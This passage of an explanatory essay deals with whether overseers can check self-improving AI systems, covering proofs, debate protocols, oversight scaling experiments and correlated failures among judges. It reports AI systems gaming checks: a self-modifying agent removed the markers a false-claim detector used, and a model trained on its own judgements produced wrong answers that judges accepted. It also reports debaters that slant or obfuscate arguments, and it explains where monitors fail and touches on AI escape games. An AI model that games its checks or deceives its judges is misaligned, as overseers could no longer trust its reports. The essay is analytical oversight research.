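This guarantee holds only in the long run. The system's early beliefs can be almost anything, as Demski and colleagues note, and a developer who must approve a successor today can't tell from the theorem whether those beliefs have become reliable. The guarantee also covers the same reasoning process after more computation, but a successor may have a new design.

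Demski and colleagues ask instead when an agent would want to modify itself. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with them is never motivated to change them, so they repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have committed to before learning what situation it was in.

Their easiest result concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If rewards depend only on what the agent does, and not on how it computes its decisions, then every plan that involves self-modification can be matched by one that produces the same outward behaviour without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent makes all its choices in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee.

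In a harder version, the agent decides one action at a time and knows only the rule by which it will make later choices. The proof then needs two strong assumptions. The first is that a self-modification can change only one response to one observation. The second is that the agent knows how good its later choice will be, or overestimates it, without knowing which choice it will make. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it, and admit that it nearly violates the Vingean principle.

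*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes that last assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice can be wrong by *ε*, a self-modification can seem better than the alternatives by at most *ε*. This bound helps only if learning reduces the error towards zero for every modification the agent could make, which the result doesn't guarantee.

Even a perfect tiling theorem would show only that an agent keeps its properties, including any blind spots.

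### Gödel machines that prove and Gödel machines that test

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after it proves that doing so now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for proofs. This requirement stops it from accepting a small gain when waiting would be better. One part of the machine works on its task, and another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe its hardware, environment, code and goal.

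That comparison requires the machine to reason about what its own proof search would later do. If the agent in Fallenstein and Soares' model keeps searching as its fallback, it becomes almost a Gödel machine, and they argue that it would then find its target very hard to prove. Like any sound verifier, the Gödel machine also misses some real improvements, infinitely many according to Moser and colleagues. Its proofs are only as reliable as its axioms about the hardware and the environment.

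Most developers of self-improving systems now use tests. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, connects these systems to the Gödel machine and sorts them by whether they improve the underlying model or the software around it, such as its prompts, memory and tools. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a coding agent edits its own program and then attempts programming tasks. The system archives the versions that work and builds later ones from them. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% without any change to the agent's language model.

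These gains did not require a proof, but the tests could be fooled. The developers also asked the system to reduce how often the agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One version scored perfectly by removing the markers that the detector used to find false claims. This failure occurred because the test counted detected false claims rather than actual ones, a problem unrelated to Löb's theorem.

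Proofs may still be useful for some properties. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in program verification and language models makes it worthwhile to require proofs for a system's changes to itself. For example, a developer could test whether a change improves performance but require proof that it leaves the monitoring code intact. The proof requirement would have blocked the version that removed the markers.

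## Can a weaker verifier check a stronger system?

Gumbau Mezquita's argument about towers of supervisors assumes that a supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss violations. Proof checking is one of many exceptions, and for some tasks computer scientists can say exactly how much weaker the checker can be.

### Checking is often easier than finding

Checking that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication, while finding those factors by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions. The first 22 primes fail, and the next one, 83, works.

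*Increasingly bizarre typos?*, an undated blog post, argues that recognising an error in a thought is often much easier than having the thought, so an AI that designs itself could reduce its errors to almost nothing whenever a decision mattered. The post assumes that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have answers a computer can check quickly but not find quickly. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. The post concedes that for loose, human-like thinking, defining "error" is about as hard as formally specifying AI.

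Freivalds' test, which bears the name of the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose a powerful but untrusted computer claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, two matrices (tables of numbers) with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each. The product has a million entries, and each takes 1,000 multiplications, so repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes about a billion. A checker can do this instead:

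1. Wait until the computer has committed itself to *C*. Then toss a coin 1,000 times to make a column *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, and multiply *A* by the result. This gives *ABr* without computing *AB*.
3. Multiply *C* by *r* and compare the two columns.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications, and each round does three of these, so a round takes about three million. If *C* is right, the columns always match. If *C* has a wrong entry in column *j*, then with all the other coin tosses fixed, changing the *j*th toss from 0 to 1 adds the correct entry to one side of the comparison and the wrong entry to the other, so the two sides can't match for both values of the toss. A wrong product therefore passes a round at most half the time. With 20 independent rounds, the chance that it passes all of them is below one in a million, and the checker does about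 6% of the original work.

These odds don't depend on the computer's ability. For each *r*, some wrong matrices would pass, so the checker has a blind spot in every round, but the computer can't exploit it without knowing the coin tosses in advance. The existence claim is therefore true for this task, but the size claim is false.

An overseer usually wants to know whether a successor is free of faults, which is harder to check than a product or a factor. Anyone can confirm that a fault exists by running the program on an input that triggers it, but no single input can prove that the program has no faults.

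### Questioning an unlimited prover

Interactive proofs let a verifier with limited time check claims of this kind by questioning a prover that has unlimited computing power but may give false answers. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

For example, suppose a machine has two switches, *x* and *y*, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and fails only when both are on. The formula *xy* equals 1 for the setting that fails and 0 for the others, so its sum over all four settings is the number of failures, 1. A dishonest prover claims the sum is 0.

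1. The verifier asks for the number of failures as a formula in *x* alone, with both values of *y* already added together. The true formula is *x*. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, but the prover has claimed 0, so it has to send a false formula, such as the constant 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number for *x* from a very large range, say 10. The true formula gives 10 and the false one gives 0. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula will almost always give a wrong value. The prover now has to defend that wrong value.
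3. The verifier asks for the formula in *y* when *x* is 10. The truth is 10*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. The prover needs them to add up to 0, so it lies again and sends the constant 0.
4. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 7, and works out the original formula itself. It gets 70, while the prover's formula gives 0, and it rejects the claim.

A real switch can't be set to 10, but the formula still has a value at 10, so the verifier can choose from a huge number of questions and the prover can't anticipate which it will ask. A machine with 100 switches has about 10^30 settings, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds. If it draws its numbers from a range of a billion and the formulas are straight lines, a false claim passes with a probability of at most one in ten million. More complicated formulas give curves that can cross several times, so the verifier needs a larger range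 to keep the probability that low.

Adi Shamir used this kind of questioning to prove in 1992 that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check this way in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns.

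The theorem has limits that matter for AI. Every problem in PSPACE is decidable, so Rice's theorem still rules out a general check on what arbitrary programs do. The honest prover may also take impossibly long, since for the machine with 100 switches it may have to add up 10^30 values before answering the first question. The claim must also be an exact mathematical statement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that Shamir's result does not carry over when the computation consults something whose inner workings nobody can write down, such as a person's judgement. For example, the verifier can set a switch to 10 in a formula, but it can't ask a person how a contract reads when a clause is ten times present.

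No interactive proof with a single prover can cover every computation that relies on human judgements. If the outcome depends on each of 10,000 judgements being right, the verifier has to check all 10,000. Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough when the computation is robust, meaning that a small share of wrong judgements can't change its outcome, because the verifier can then rely on spot checks. If at least 1% of the judgements must be wrong before the outcome changes, 500 random checks will miss all the wrong ones less than 1% of the time. The full protocol is more complicated, because later questions may depend on earlier answers. It is reasonable to expect a summary of many opinions to be robust, but a search for a single malicious line in a large program isn't.

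### Debate between two AI systems

Adding a second prover removes the need for a formula. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show where that claim holds.

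Suppose two debaters are asked how many primes there are below 1,000. The answer is 168, but one debater, Alice, says 169. She has to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and says 95 and 74. The other debater, Bob, knows that the upper half contains only 73 and challenges that count. Alice divides it again, Bob again picks a half with a wrong count, and after about ten steps they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime and whether Alice's totals add up. If the range includes all numbers of up to 100 binary digits, about 100 steps are enough.

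A polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect debaters. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds when the judge relies on human judgement. In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels to support opposing answers.

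The original theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. In exchange, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge, although the judge reads only a small part of it.

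### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob can always work out which half is wrong in the prime-counting debate, but in 2020 Beth Barnes described a case where he can't. Suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but can only guess which, so he will probably lose.

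Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the argument is wrong but the judge can't find out, so the whole procedure has a blind spot. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that such arguments arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing them.

In their remedy, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. She is rewarded if she is right and penalized if she is wrong, in proportion to Bob's error. If exactly one of ten parts is false and neither side can tell which, Bob can give each part a 90% chance. If Alice says that one of these figures is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing.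 Bob can therefore maintain that the whole claim is false without having to say where the error is.

This works against any dishonest prover, on average over many questions, provided the estimator has somewhat more computing power. The extra cost grows exponentially with the number of parts, so Alice can only divide a claim into a few at a time. An honest prover can be sure of winning only under two further assumptions:

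- The prover can answer every part it raises. It can't rely on a step that it is unable to verify itself.
- The argument is stable, so that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion.

If 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, 15 of them would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the argument that the drug works is fairly stable. An argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary, is very unstable. Even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, it can be certain that one of them is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol will reject some correct arguments of this kind, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. A verifier that rejects every successor without a proof makes the same kind of error. They suggest leaving mathematical steps to software that checks proofs mechanically and using debate for claims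 that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The protocol guarantees less than Freivalds' test. It rewards the prover for being right on almost all questions, but it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on any particular one, and the result applies only if training leads both sides to play nearly as well as they can. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error.

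### Oversight across a measured gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well current AI systems catch each other, which theorems about ideal players don't show. Language models played four games, each between an overseer, called the Guard, and an adversary, called Houdini. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A 400-point lead in Elo means winning about ten times out of eleven. Each model also received separate ratings for its skill as Guard and as Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to show how these skills rise with general ability, then used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an adversary 400 points stronger than the overseer.

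| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one hidden killer among them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after three rounds | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program altered to fail on one chosen input | Both sides improve, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
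| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseers improve, adversaries stay about level | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. In Backdoor Code, the more capable adversaries won more often only because more of their altered programs worked. The overseer was no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it.

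These percentages assume the best possible chain of overseers. In a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model and checks the next. If each check succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. Each extra link makes the individual checks easier but adds another chance to fail. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage over adversaries of equal general ability, oversight and adversarial skill both rise point for point with that ability, and the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. By Engels and colleagues' formula, one check succeeds 9% of the time, a chain of two 25%, a chain of four 33%, and a chain of eight 27%. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, a single check works best.

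These results give mixed support to the size claim. In three of the four games, greater ability helped overseers more than adversaries, so a laboratory that kept the gap small could expect oversight to improve as models did. But the estimated success rates generally fall as the gap widens, and at 400 points oversight mostly fails. These estimates are also rough. The 14 models, the best of them a version of GPT-4o, span only 274 rating points, so a 400-point gap lies outside the data. The adversaries were following instructions to deceive, and nobody ran a chain of checks. The calculation treats the checks as independent and counts a model as trustworthy once it has passed its check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the unverified alignment of overseer AIs a core research gap.

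Newer experiments help explain why debate sometimes fails. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises earlier work in which debate significantly outperformed asking a weak AI judge directly only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for its answer, in the three most capable of five model pairings. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and debate had no effect.

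Experiments have given conflicting results on how long a debate should be. In that study, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. But when *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train models under a deliberately weakened judge, adding a rebuttal raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached without one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two AI systems work through their disagreement together. With the weakest judge, this improved results by an average of 6.3% over debate, but it did slightly worse than debate when the judges were stronger.

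Most of these judges were AI models standing in for people, which may be misleading. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), whose title is its main finding, kept the debater the same and measured each judge's accuracy before the debate began.

### What the checks take for granted

Like the proof about the medical pump, Freivalds' test covers only the stated claim, here that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*. If an engineer has loaded last month's data into *A*, the wrong answer passes every round. The verifier can detect any error in the calculation, but the people who write the claim can still leave something out.

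Even a well-chosen claim covers only part of what happens in a debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements, and may choose among them for a purpose of its own. For example, a system defending a safe design might pick examples that also make the judge distrust a rival supplier. The verdict would be right, but nobody would have examined the judge's new opinion of the supplier. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater can slant its reports slightly without hurting its chances of winning, and the information it conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for persistent slant across rounds reduces this opportunity but requires more work from the verifier.

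Repeating a check helps only if its errors are random. Each round of Freivalds' test uses new coin tosses, so its errors are independent, but human judges share weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as jargon, padding or fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

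The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulated versions that had swayed at least one AI judge, and none of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own. But even a modest bias can make a majority vote unreliable. If each of 1,001 judges has a 54% chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. If bias lowers each judge's chance by 8.6 percentage points, to 45.4%, the majority is wrong more than 99% of the time. Training adds to the danger because it rewards whatever convinces the judge, including errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose theorem treats human judgement as the standard of truth, list systematic human error among the problems that still need solving.

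The last assumption is that the system checked is the one that runs. Freivalds' test checks an answer, so it works regardless of which machine produced the answer or whether someone has tampered with that machine. A certificate about a successor's code, however, is useful only if the server runs that code. Developers can compare the files, but then they rely on the server to report accurately what it has loaded.

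Debate has a wider gap of this kind. Irving and colleagues intended it mainly for training and wrote that the finished system can answer without a debate. Its users would then depend on habits it learned under supervision, with no opponent to challenge its answers. A company could instead run a debate before every important decision and pay for the extra computation and judging time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using debate or any similar protocol in production.

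## What do AI overseers miss in experiments, and do several different ones help?

A company that doesn't use debate can ask a model to review its own work, or ask another model to judge it. Researchers have tested both, and in several experiments the overseer missed errors that it had the knowledge to catch.

### A model's own mistakes

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether language models overlook errors because they don't know better or because the errors are their own. It put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue as if it had written the mistake itself. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 makes, and the mistake was the answer 3. The model corrected the 3 when it came from the user, but when the 3 was in its own reply, the model stopped there without correcting it.

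The tests covered 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with a planted reasoning error, and 448 problems with errors that models had really made. Tsui ran them on 14 open models, none of them trained to reason at length before answering, and measured the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) ÷ (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The average blind spot was 64.5%. This is a relative shortfall, not the share of errors the models missed. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because 28% is 65% lower than 80%.

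The planted errors probably make the effect look larger than it is in ordinary use. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. This shows they could catch at least that share, but they may have missed many of the others because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them.

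Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used to teach models how to answer. People who write these examples usually submit a finished version, so the examples rarely show anyone noticing a mistake partway through and correcting it. Words such as "wait" and "however" often introduce a correction, and the median example in five ordinary training sets contained none of them. In two sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

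Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The word hints that there is an error but doesn't identify it. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, and this worked on maths problems even though more than 98% of the examples came from other subjects. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

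So this blind spot was a behavior learned in training, and developers could change it. But it appeared in both large and small models, and someone had to compare the two conditions to discover that the models could already correct the errors.

Asking a model to review its work repeatedly may not help. Suppose it misreads "per week" as "per day" on 2% of prescriptions, and on the same ones each time. Ten reviews will then catch no more of those errors than one. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, proves more generally that if the writer and the reviewer share weaknesses, and the reviewer has no other source of information about the truth, then any number of reviews can reveal no more about correctness than those shared weaknesses do. Brilliant stresses that someone has to measure whether a real system meets this assumption. A program that runs tests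 or checks proofs doesn't meet it, because the program adds information of its own.

### Training against a judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied what happens when a model learns from an AI judge that has no answer key. The procedure had three steps:

1. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several answers to each of a set of school maths problems.
2. The same model judged whether each answer was correct.
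3. Training made the model more likely to produce answers like those it had accepted and less likely to produce answers like those it had rejected.

Zhou knew the correct answers but used them only to audit the results. The model had to answer in a format that discouraged reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The model had learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate didn't rise and accuracy improved by about three percentage points.

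A larger judge, or one from another developer, might catch these mistakes. Zhou showed the same answers to several judges, of which only Qwen3-4B had been used in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
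| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, where all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These figures come from the mildest of three runs. The larger Qwen judges did better than the small one, but the 14B model still accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers after training. If the panel's members had erred independently at the rates shown, they would have unanimously accepted 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% after. The panel did worse than that both times, so its members shared some errors. But most of the rise came from answers becoming more convincing to each judge separately.

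Zhou then trained the model against the panel. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

A change in procedure worked much better. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one given, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the given answer throughout. Its own answers were right 97% of the time, so like Tsui's models, it had the knowledge it needed but hadn't used it. Zhou's explanation is that a judge looking at a finished answer considers how plausible it seems, and that having to commit to its own answer first prevents this.

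A judge that solves each problem itself and accepts only matching answers will accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the model it judges. Its rate of wrong acceptances therefore can't exceed its own error rate, about 7% here. Zhou also used such a judge for training, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

Having a judge write its own solution first requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that it can match exactly. In a programming test, Zhou had a judge choose among 16 candidate programs and compared how often it approved its choice with how often that choice passed hidden tests. Writing a solution first narrowed the difference from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8B judge. For a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the difference widened from 59 to 64 points. An overseer whose successor can do things that it can't would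 be in the small judge's position. It would need a check that is easier than the task, like Freivalds' test for matrix products.

Capability does limit the damage in another way, because the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five points by being convincing. When Zhou let the models reason, they were right 76% to 88% of the time and the excess fell to between 8.6 and 12.5 points. Even then, the judge in one test accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The danger is therefore greatest on problems the model usually gets wrong, which probably include much frontier research.

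Zhou's models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the main tests used school maths. When Gemma-3-12B replaced Qwen as the model being trained, the judge's acceptance rate rose clearly in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

### A superhuman player with a weak spot

The board game Go offers a test with a much more capable system. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network estimates who is winning, and its search then examines possible continuations. Each position the search examines is called a visit.

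Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It could make unlimited queries to KataGo's network, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the opponent won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a superhuman setting, and 72% at ten million visits. Yet it loses to human amateurs.

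The attack wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't react to the danger until it is too late. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

The ring attack was the second attack Wang and colleagues found. Their first opponent tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into ending the game early while KataGo was behind. They added a rule that prevented this and ran the same training again, and the new opponent found the ring attack.

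Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three ways of repairing the weakness. In each case they trained new attackers against the repaired program:

- KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training. A new attacker beat the network from December 2023 in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, adds that its win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. Another attacker then won 56% at 65,536 visits against the network from May 2024, the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested.
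- They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a winning strategy and KataGo learned to resist it. The last attacker won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits.
- They built a strong Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the old design was to blame. It lost 78% of games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits.

The repaired programs usually beat the attackers they had trained against, and new attacks became harder to find. One attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits against the program from the nine rounds, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap. They also found a new weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, but most of the reliable attacks used rings. KataGo's developer made the same point about two of the attacks in the online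 discussion of *Beyond the Board*. The program therefore seems to have one main weakness rather than hundreds. But KataGo didn't learn the danger of rings from a great many examples, although people can explain it to a beginner.

Part of KataGo does an overseer's job by judging whether a position is good, although KataGo itself isn't an overseer. It misjudges rings of stones, but this rarely affects the result of ordinary games because almost nobody builds them. That is presumably why playing against itself never corrected the fault. An error rate from ordinary cases can therefore be a very poor guide to what happens when something searches for errors.

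Zhou's experiment showed that training against an overseer can amount to such a search even if the system has no wish to deceive. Developers can limit this by keeping some checks out of training, as Zhou did with the correct answers. But if they keep revising the system until it passes a check, they are in effect training against that check too.

### Faults that someone has already named

There is also evidence that AI systems can correct faults in other AI systems. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated alignment researchers, AI systems that work on making AI safer, had mitigated all ten failures it gave them to work on. This supports the hope that more capable AI systems will help to repair such faults.

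The result is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has named. Even if Anthropic had drawn the ten at random from all the failures its models have, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of about 74%, since a system with that rate succeeds ten times in a row about 5% of the time. And nobody can draw at random from faults they don't know about. Someone has to notice a failure and find a way to tell whether it has gone away before it can become a target. The result is therefore about correcting known faults and doesn't test for blind spots, which are faults an overseer fails to detect.

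Developers can test detection by planting faults and counting how many an overseer finds, which works for the kinds of fault they think to plant. They can also estimate how many faults remain by comparing two searches. Suppose team A finds 40 faults in a system, team B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. B found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If the teams search independently, B's 30 faults should also be about 60% of the total, which makes the total about 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four remain.

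The method works only if the teams miss different faults. Suppose both teams are copies of the same model and the system contains another 50 faults in a blind spot they share. Neither team finds any of these, so the two lists stay the same and the estimate is still four.

### Several checks with a shared flaw

The hope that several overseers together will catch what one misses rests on the same assumption. If independent checks each miss 1% of faults, two together miss one fault in 10,000, and three miss one in a million.

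Common-cause failures reduce this gain. If each check still misses 1% of faults, but a tenth of those misses are shared by every check, then adding more such checks cannot bring the combined miss rate below 0.1%.

| Number of checks | Faults missed if the checks are independent | Faults missed if a tenth of the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

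The second check removes almost nine-tenths of the missed faults. The third adds almost nothing, and no number of further checks of this kind can bring the rate below 0.1%. A shared design fault sets the same kind of limit when several computers vote. To get below 0.1%, developers need a check without the shared flaw. One that caught just half of the shared faults would lower the limit to 0.05%.

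In 1986, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such programs would fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students at two American universities. Each student independently wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After the programs had passed a preliminary test, Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million inputs.

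Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently, and on two inputs eight failed at once. Some students had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs, so checks can fail together even when they don't share a fault.

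The experiment also shows how much diversity can help. Suppose three of the programs vote, and the vote fails whenever at least two of them do. The published counts imply that the vote would fail on average on about 37 inputs in a million, against about 700 for a single program, which is a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 30.

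Those programmers were students working on one small problem, and human programmers may share fewer habits than AI models trained on much the same text.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far the mistakes of language models overlap. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

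CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if they erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so their expected agreement is about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of zero means that they agree no more than independent models would. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a confident answer from a near guess.

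Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, so that models copied from one another wouldn't distort the result. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. Brilliant cites a larger study of more than 350 models, by Kim and colleagues, that found something similar. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

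Judges also tended to favor models that made the same mistakes they did. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. After allowing for differences in accuracy, they found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 between a judge's similarity to a model and the marks it gave that model. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%. A company can therefore end up with a biased judge even if it doesn't let a model judge itself.

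In another experiment, small models labelled data and larger models learned from the labels. The larger models generally improved more when their mistakes had differed from the small models' mistakes before this training. So an overseer that differs from the model it oversees is more useful for training that model as well as for judging it.

This evidence is limited because it comes from multiple-choice tests, the models are now old, and the results are correlations. Some of the shared mistakes may also be correct answers, because if the answer key is wrong, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

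Greater similarity also doesn't mean that more errors go undetected in total. Suppose two older models are each wrong on 40% of questions, independently of each other, so both are wrong on 16%. Two newer models are each wrong on only 10%, but half of their errors are shared, so both are wrong on 5%. The newer models are more alike, and each catches only 50% of the other's errors, compared with 60% for the older models. But the share of questions that both get wrong has fallen by more than two-thirds. The size claim is about this share, which Goel and colleagues' measure doesn't give directly.

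### Alignment techniques that fail together

Developers could combine methods that work in different ways. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) asked which conditions would make each of seven alignment techniques fail. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all of them fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the rate stays at 10%.

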